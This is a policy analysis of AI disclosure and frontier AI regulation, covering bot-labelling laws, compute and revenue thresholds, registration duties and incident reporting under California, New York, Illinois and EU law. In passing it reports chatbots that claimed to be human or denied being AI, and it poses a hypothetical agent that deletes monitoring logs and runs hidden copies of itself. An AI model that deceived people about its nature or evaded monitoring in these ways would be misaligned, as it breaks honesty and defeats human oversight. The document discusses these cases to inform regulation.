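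| Law and start date | Who must disclose | When | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, July 2019 | Anyone using a bot to deceive a person over a sale or a vote | No fixed moment, but clearly and conspicuously | Any use without intent to deceive | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| China's labelling measures, September 2025 | Generating services, platforms and people who post | When the service produces the content and when someone posts it | A user may ask for a copy without the visible label; the service then keeps logs for six months | Set by other Chinese laws |
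| California SB 243, January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors always, then every three hours | Customer-service bots, some game characters and smart speakers | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), August 2026 | Providers of systems that interact with people | At the first interaction at the latest | Obvious cases; authorised crime-fighting | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for small firms, whichever is lower |

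### Forms of the flag, and how they fail

A spoken notice suits telephone calls. The European Commission wants an explicit statement at the start, repeated where a long call makes that appropriate, and does not accept a distinctive tone alone. The notice is less reliable if the model that conducts the conversation also produces it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a *WIRED* test of a customer-service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily persuaded it to claim to be human. It told them that the patient would never know. A fixed sentence that plays before the model starts is harder to circumvent, and the committee notes that it is simple to program, but it doesn't stop the bot from claiming to be human later in the call.

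Written labels can also fail when the chatbot denies being an AI. Meta put "AI by Meta" under the names of its celebrity-styled chatbots, along with a line stating that AI generated the messages. When *WIRED* asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal" and kept to this under repeated questioning. A user may well believe a confident denial over a small label. This is why AB 410 would have required truthful answers as well as a first notice, and why the Commission requires disclosure whenever someone asks. People also stop noticing labels they see all day, so the Commission advises against showing more of them than the setting calls for.

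In 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission from California and Nevada to fit cars with turquoise marker lights that come on when the car is driving itself. No other lamp on the road uses the colour, so other drivers won't confuse it with a brake light or a police car, but they do have to know what it means. The lights might also encourage drivers to cut in front of the car, since there is little risk in doing so if they know it will always brake.

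A *watermark* is a mark inside the content. In text, a common method is for the model to favour certain words, according to a secret pattern, wherever several would do equally well. Readers don't notice, but a detector that has the pattern can count the favoured words and check whether there are more than chance would explain. Short passages contain too few words for this test, and rewording the text gradually removes the pattern. Because people can't see a watermark, the Commission does not accept it as a way of telling them that they are talking to a machine. It is meant for the separate duty to mark content, and according to William Fry's summary, a mark without an available detector doesn't satisfy that duty either.

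Companies are now building such marks on a large scale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. California has a similar law for generative systems with more than a million monthly users, which requires visible and hidden marks and a standalone detection tool. Its start date was postponed to 2 August 2026, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation (Mayer Brown, 2025).

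#### The shibboleth

Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), by a group of linguists, computer scientists and lawyers, makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that every autonomous AI should have to produce a cryptographic token on demand, to a human or to another machine. The group called the token a shibboleth, after the biblical password that exposed outsiders by their accent. Its starting example was Google Duplex, a program that booked appointments by phone and said "um" and "uh" like a person. In newspaper tests in 2019, Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot.

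The token would identify its bearer unmistakably as artificial and contain a product identifier. For agents that keep learning while in use, it would also contain a fingerprint of their ownership and training history, so that people could trace who was responsible for the agents' actions. The proposal doesn't specify the cryptography, but a digital signature would be the obvious choice. The maker signs the token with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge a signature.

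The group itself noted that it was unclear what counts as an agent when a human worker supervises a program that turns brief notes into fluent prose. It also noted that people might fraudulently produce tokens and pretend to be bots to escape blame for something they had said. A signature doesn't solve this, because a person could run a genuine bot and pass on its token.

The reverse problem seems worse: although a valid token is good evidence that a machine is involved, a missing one is no evidence of a human. A fraudster can build a bot that, like a human, never produces a token. The on-demand design makes this harder to notice, since the victim has to be suspicious enough to ask. Walsh's version, in which the machine identifies itself without being asked, at least protects people who suspect nothing, provided its operator obeys the law.

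All of these flags share that weakness, and it may get worse as compliance improves. If nearly every machine identifies itself, people will reasonably assume that any voice without a disclosure is human, which makes the few dishonest operators more believable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that fraudsters would not disclose, but argued that honest notices would teach people, especially older people, how common bots are and make them more careful in general. Both effects are plausible, and nobody seems to have measured which is larger. The committee's point is probably stronger while many people still don't know that a machine can sound like a relative.

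### What disclosure does to people

Experiments show that a notice can change what people do a great deal, or hardly at all.

For *Machines vs. Humans* (*Marketing Science*, 2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to receive a sales call from a voice bot or a human. Customers who did not know they were talking to a bot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation began, purchases fell by nearly 80%. Customers who were told this became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot and its script were the same.

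That is a lot of money compared with a $2,500 penalty that a prosecutor has to seek. The study also found that the loss was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call, which gives companies a reason to delay it. The EU prohibits that delay by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. The effect may have shrunk since the study, because it was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and many more people now have.

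Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found a different result for political persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of several policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

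The studies differ too much to compare directly, since one tested phone calls in which people were asked for money and the other tested a short text with no request. The results probably differ because the customers treated the notice as a reason to end the call, while the readers weighed the argument. If so, an identification duty helps people who would rather not deal with a machine, but does little for those who carry on, because they can be persuaded as easily as before.

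Voluntary compliance may be rare because disclosure can reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work, including teachers who used it for grading. Others trusted them less than people who kept quiet about using it. The experiments were about people who use AI rather than bots that pose as humans, but the incentive is similar, because whoever discloses first loses trust while competitors stay silent. A law that requires everyone to disclose removes that disadvantage.

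### A machine, but how dangerous?

In 1865, people who saw a red flag could tell roughly how dangerous the approaching vehicle was, because almost every vehicle that followed one was a heavy steam engine. People can't judge the danger of an AI system from the notice "This is an AI", because the same notice covers a program that suggests recipes and an agent that can break into a company's network.

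The label can make a machine seem more dangerous or more trustworthy than it is. A turquoise lamp on a self-driving car may make others nervous even if the car drives better than most people. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may make it seem more trustworthy, but has no bearing on whether its medical advice is sound. The AI Act's recitals warn against reading too much into compliance, and the European Commission explains that a system can meet every transparency duty and still be illegal to use, as with software that reads employees' emotions at work.

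If the Anthropic model that submitted 20 visa applications had marked each one as the work of an AI, the State Department might have sorted them out sooner. Officials still would not have known from the mark that the model was supposed to be filling in a practice form, or whether it had done anything similar elsewhere. The Stanford token is the only one of these flags that would carry a product identifier officials could use to find out, and it would help them only if somebody kept a record of what each product was and had done.

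## Which developers and models are covered

A state office can't keep a file on every AI program, so a law that aims to find dangerous systems early needs a *trigger*, a fact about a developer or model that makes the duties apply. An accident can trigger a duty to report it, but a duty to register must depend on something people can know beforehand. Legislators have tried four triggers for registration: the computation used in training, money, measured capability, and designation by an authority.

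### Training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats the three state laws as covering the same developers.

A developer can estimate its total training computation before training starts with the rule C = 6ND, where C is the computation in FLOPs, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses on any one piece of text), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOPs. Working back from the error to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOPs.

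The rule works well on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey's law review note, cites an estimate of 3.14 × 10^23. (Lindsey calls this just over 3 percent of 10^26, but it is about 0.3 percent.)

Now take a model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

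C = 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

California's law covers this model, and so do the other three. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens comes out very differently:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. These are the published figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that was among the best of its time. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Anyone who put the larger number into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was over the EU threshold.

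The formula describes the first and usually longest stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California adds the computation from these later stages to the total, and New York and Illinois use the same wording.

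Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than the first stage because the model has to write the attempts as well as learn from them, so roughly 8ND is a better estimate than 6ND. To reach 10^25 through reinforcement learning alone, the smaller model above would have to produce and learn from about 23 trillion tokens, well over the 14.8 trillion used in its first stage. Few developers would have considered that in 2024, but they have since put a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning. A law that counted only the first stage would therefore leave out more of the total each year.

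A company that uses little computing power to adapt someone else's model is probably outside the RAISE Act, even if the adapted model exceeds the threshold. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the Act's final text, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold in training the model. Suppose a small firm takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs and uses another 10^22 to tailor it to legal work. The tailored model arguably exceeds the threshold, since the total includes the original run, but the firm itself has used only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

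Because of the words "intends to use," a company becomes a frontier developer, and the law starts to apply to it, when it begins a training run it plans to take past 10^26 operations, even though the model doesn't yet work.

### Revenue and the cost of training

The state laws sort companies that meet the computation test by revenue. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

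Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents and publish a short factual report with each new model, including details such as its release date, its intended uses and how to contact the company. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking those penalties.

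Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to which ones are building dangerous models. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count as a large developer because of its grocery sales, while a start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing on sale would not. The test also lags by up to a year. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

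#### SB 1047 and its cost test

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a model only if training it both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At 2024 prices, the two tests covered roughly the same models, and the cost test looked like a harmless extra protection for small companies.

Lindsey explains that the bill's $100 million cost test would not have stayed harmless as training costs fell. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million by 2029. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations would cost $310 million at the 2024 price and meet both of the bill's tests. At the 2029 price, the same model would cost $62 million and the bill would no longer apply, although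 the model would be just as powerful. By then a model would need about 3.2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the amount of computation needed for the bill to apply would have more than tripled without a vote in the legislature.

The projection may overstate this, because Lindsey attributes part of the fall to better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations a task needs but not the price of each one. Still, some evidence suggests that prices were dropping quickly. Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, with slightly under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. That figure came from a business professor who said he got it from the company's press office, and Lindsey accepts that it is debatable.

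Companies tend to spend their savings on bigger training runs, so SB 1047 would probably have continued to cover the most expensive models, but it would have stopped covering the ones just behind them. Starting in 2027, the bill would have allowed a state agency to change the computation threshold but not to lower the dollar threshold. The agency could therefore have exempted more models, but could not have restored coverage of those that had fallen below the dollar threshold.

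SB 1047 would also have required much more than warnings, so its coverage mattered more. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

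In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected to the bill's choice of models as well as to the strictness of its rules. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would apply strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.

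SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, addressed only part of this criticism. It dropped the cost test and most of the strict duties but kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations. In some ways it covers developers just as narrowly as the bill he vetoed, which suggests that a law's political chances depend more on what it requires of developers than on how it selects them.

New York briefly had a cost test too. According to a law firm's alert on JD Supra, the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to change the text, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency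 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the definitions into line with California's, which improved the law by removing the cost test but also removed the rule on distillation.

### Measured capability

The most direct approach would be to cover models based on what they can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice make a pathogen. An early version of SB 1047 partly did this by covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the computation threshold. Legislators removed the clause by the summer of 2024 after pressure from technology firms, and Lindsey treats the removal as a case of politics weakening a bill.

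The clause would have covered efficient models, but it would have been hard to apply because developers would have had to predict a model's performance before building it. A wrong prediction could have put them in breach.

Testing the finished model avoids the guesswork but comes later, when the model may already be in use inside the company. The result also depends on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. A developer that runs its own tests has an incentive to be careless, a concern Arnold and Llerena raise about risk assessments. A model that passes may also fail a few months later because somebody has connected it to better software.

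None of the three state laws uses capability to decide who is covered. They do require each large developer to describe how it sets and tests its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The California committee notes that SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular standard for this. Companies therefore decide where their thresholds lie, but they can't ignore the ones they publish, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law.

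### Designation by an authority

A law can also let officials decide which models are covered. The EU does this alongside its computation threshold. According to METR, the European AI Office can exempt a model above 10^25 FLOPs or decide that one below it is covered. The EU regulator may consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, energy use, test results and the number of users, among other things, according to a summary quoted in the California committee's analysis. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a wide reach. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the regulator to a model that does not meet the numerical criteria.

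Under the proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act, only developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have to report. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, says the department would designate models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The department would set the capability thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security experts.

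This would let the government respond to a small but dangerous model without waiting for a new statute. But officials can't designate a model they haven't heard of. If a company trained a new model and used it only internally, the Commerce Department might have no reason to look at it until something went wrong, and the company would have no duty to report in the meantime. Designation works better alongside a duty to register large training runs, so that officials learn about those models and can decide whether they need more attention. Designation also gives officials wide discretion, which a company with friends in the department might hope to use.

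California has moved away from designation. SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models with power to update the coverage rules, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave similar power to the attorney general. Under SB 53 as passed, the Department of Technology can only recommend rule changes to the legislature, every year starting by 1 January 2027. It may suggest criteria based on capability instead of computation or revenue. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, still listed which companies to cover among California's design choices.

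### Is computation a good proxy for danger?

In 1896, Parliament used weight to decide which vehicles to regulate, exempting those under three tons from the rules for traction engines. Weight was easy to check and somewhat related to how much damage a vehicle could cause, though a light car at speed could also kill people. Training computation is likewise fairly easy to check and somewhat related to how much harm a model could cause, though a model trained with less of it could also be dangerous.

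The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that a developer knows early how much compute a model will use. The company has to build or rent the computers months in advance, and it can calculate the total from how many chips will run and for how long. An auditor could check that figure against purchase records or cloud bills. Developers can't get test scores until the model exists, or user counts until after its release.

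Computation is also connected with capability. The California committee observes that AI has progressed mostly through scaling, meaning the use of more resources in training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those that took the most computation to train. The connection is loose, but few other facts about an unfinished model are as informative.

The thresholds also help small developers. A training run large enough to be covered costs tens of millions of dollars, so a university laboratory or a start-up with twenty employees can usually tell that it is exempt without paying for a risk assessment. Reason Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, praises the clear and narrow scope of SB 53's thresholds in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

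Reason also makes a strong case against keeping the threshold fixed. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, which halves the computation needed for the same capability. At this rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOPs after about four and a half years, and with the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs of the smaller worked example after about six and a half. The 16-month figure matches an older estimate for image recognition, and progress on language models has probably been faster.

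A fixed threshold can be too wide as well as too narrow, because over time it covers more unexceptional models. Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the 10^26 threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in 2026, still counted only a handful but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, most of the models above the threshold in 2030 will be well behind the best.

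Distillation makes the second fault worse. Training the large model takes most of the computation, and the smaller model then learns many of the same abilities with much less. Under the state laws, the smaller model's total computation seems to include only its own training. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which should include at least some of what a distilled model learns from. It is unclear how an outsider would check that figure, especially if the data came from another developer's model.

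Computation used after training isn't counted anywhere. Many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies together. A model below the threshold may do more harm if it works for a week than a larger one that answers in a second.

Carnegie cites DeepSeek's models as an example of risk below the 10^26 threshold. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. The results suggest that a model below the threshold can be less secure than one above it, but whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on what it can do once its safeguards are bypassed.

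Specialised models are the hardest to cover. Lindsey imagines one much smaller than GPT-3 and trained only on material useful for building a nuclear or biological weapon. Nathan Calvin, who advised on SB 1047, has argued that regulation cannot reach such models however a legislature defines its coverage. That seems too pessimistic, at least for biology. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The lower threshold would still have missed the smallest models, but it shows that a computation threshold can vary with the type of data.

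Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California Legislature's finding in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

How much these faults matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the company may not release the model, a bad proxy does a lot of harm, and Newsom had reason to worry. If the company only has to fill in a form, a threshold that covers too many models does little harm, but one that covers too few leaves officials unaware of models they should ask about. That favours a fairly low computation threshold for registration, such as the EU's, with testing or designation to decide who faces heavier duties.

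### Registering with an authority

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model that meets the threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. A provider usually knows from its training plan that the model will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation, and the Commission can accept or reject this argument. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider did not notify it, and must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

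Illinois and New York register the company instead. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three contacts for officials. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half, so a developer that goes public, as Anthropic plans to, will have much less to disclose about its owners.

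The list of required contents doesn't include the names of the company's models, how much computation they took or what they can do. The Illinois agency may ask for more on its form, but a developer that gave only what the statute lists would provide contact details and very little information about why the state might need to contact it.

New York's duty is almost identical. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the same information as Illinois, but with renewal every two years instead of every year. In both states, developers must file again sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. Both states charge registered companies for the cost of running the system and publish a list of who has filed, without contact details. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

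New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Department of Financial Services office that runs the portal is separate from the enforcement unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced a week later, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

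The penalty written specifically for failing to register is $1,000 a day, although Chip Dispatch's headline cited fines of $1 million. Over a year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general might be able to seek more. New York and Illinois both allow up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones, and in both states the daily penalty is in addition to any other. A court would have to decide whether a missing disclosure statement counts as such a document.

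California has no comparable register. Its officials identify covered companies from the frameworks and model reports that developers publish and the summaries that large developers send in.

| Registration duty | Who files | What they file | When | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOPs | Notice to the Commission, with information showing that the model meets the test | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
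| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | From 1 January 2027, then every year | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | By 1 January 2027, then every two years | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees |
| Executive Order 14110, rescinded | Companies training models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; owners of very large computing clusters | Training plans, security measures and safety test results; for clusters, location and computing power | On an ongoing basis; every quarter under a proposed rule | None in the order itself |

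The federal government once asked for much more than either state does. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. The order also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a certain size, which gave officials a way to notice large unreported training runs.

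The department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal registration duty has replaced it.

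## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

A company can stay on New York's register for years without telling the state anything about how its models behave. The state gets that information only through a duty to report incidents, and how much it gets depends on which events count and how soon developers must report them.

### One report under SB 53

Suppose a large frontier developer uses one of its models as an agent to maintain the company's software, and a monitoring program logs every command the agent gives. On Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer notices gaps in the log. It turns out that the agent has been deleting entries and running extra copies of itself on company servers during the missing hours. Nobody has been harmed, and nothing has left the company.

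The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text as enacted, lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. This means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
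- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. No harm is necessary, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

The agent hurt nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply. Deleting log entries looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and no test provoked it. But the rule also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and engineers might disagree about that. One might argue that a model able to hide spare copies of itself could hide something much worse. Another might point out that the copies were doing routine work and that the fault took an afternoon to fix. The developer makes this judgement itself, and if it finds no material increase,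 it has nothing to report.

If it decides otherwise, it has 15 days from discovering the incident, until 16 March. The Act doesn't define discovery, so the company could argue that the 15 days began only when its engineers had ruled out an ordinary software fault, not when one of them first saw a gap.

The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a secure portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach the logs, explain the cause or describe the repair. If it later learns that the incident began months earlier than it reported, it may amend the report but doesn't have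 to.

If the incident could kill or badly injure someone at any moment, a shorter deadline applies, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The rule has an odd gap, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of those require somebody to have been hurt. Read literally, it would not cover a developer that learns a stranger has used its model to prepare a pathogen and is about to release it, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

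Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The statute's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from disclosure under California's public records law. It also lets Cal OES or the attorney general share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

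From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The March incident would first appear in the report due in January 2028, ten months after the engineer saw the gap, and probably only as part of a total. So few companies train models above California's threshold that Cal OES may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous. People in the industry could guess which company was involved from one sentence about an agent that deleted its own logs.

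### Incidents that count only after someone is hurt

California's requirement of death or injury matters most for stolen model weights, because nobody can undo the theft. The developer has no incident to report to Cal OES until the theft leads to someone's death or injury. Even then, the developer may not know about the harm, because the thief runs the model on other computers and the developer has no logs from them. A company could discover on the same day that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model and never have to file an incident report.

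The threshold for loss of control is lower than for catastrophic risk, because one person's physical injury is enough. An agent that escaped from its developer and emptied a thousand bank accounts without physically injuring anyone would not meet the threshold.

The bank accounts would not count as a catastrophe either unless the losses passed $1 billion. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If copies of a model extorted $10 million from each of 150 companies, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 150 incidents and that none qualified. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control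 of its developer or user. A $2 billion cyberattack would not qualify if a gang used a model as a tool and directed each step.

These limits were partly a concession to the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. The Act's opening findings still describe a wider purpose, which is timely reporting so that government can respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But a newly discovered capability is not on the list of reportable incidents.

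### Quarterly summaries of internal use

SB 53 partly makes up for this by separately requiring large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public.

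In the example, the agent that deleted its logs might appear in the first-quarter summary even if the developer had decided that the deletion was not a critical safety incident. But it would appear only if the developer had assessed the risk, and only in as much detail as the developer chose to give. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, makes this criticism in its recommended amendments to SB 53, published alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to share the summaries with anyone.

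### Other deadlines

New York and Illinois have adopted California's approach with a shorter deadline. The EU's deadlines vary with the type of harm. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives the deadlines for developers of the most powerful models. Article 73 of the Act has separate deadlines for *high-risk systems*, meaning AI put to sensitive uses such as recruitment or the control of a power grid.

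| Law or proposal | What the developer reports | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Department of Financial Services |
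| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice, in use since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | European AI Office |
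| EU AI Act, Article 73, little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Dangerous behaviour, dangerous capabilities, weight theft and near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or continuing risks | US Secretary of Commerce |

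Article 73 was due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an EU amending regulation postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover hardly any systems.

From January, New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines will probably matter more than California's longer one. All three state laws cover the same companies and use similar definitions, so a developer with an incident to report on 1 March would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 4 March. The developer could wait another twelve days to report it to California, but would gain little by doing so.

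A report filed quickly will contain little detail. After three days, the engineers may know that log entries are missing but not why the agent deleted them. The Code of Practice therefore requires follow-up reports. According to METR, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports must give the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns found through monitoring, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. The signatory must keep the documents for at least five years and tell the businesses and people who use its models how to report incidents. California gives developers five times as long as New York to file the first report and doesn't require a second.

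The EU Code also covers thefts of model weights that SB 53 does not. It treats copying weights out of a secure environment as a cybersecurity breach, and a serious breach must be reported within five days, whether or not anyone has been injured.

### A European definition written for something else

The Code can't change the Act, however, and LawAI argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits models badly. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote the definition for *systems*, meaning products set up for a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models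 and reused the definition without adapting it.

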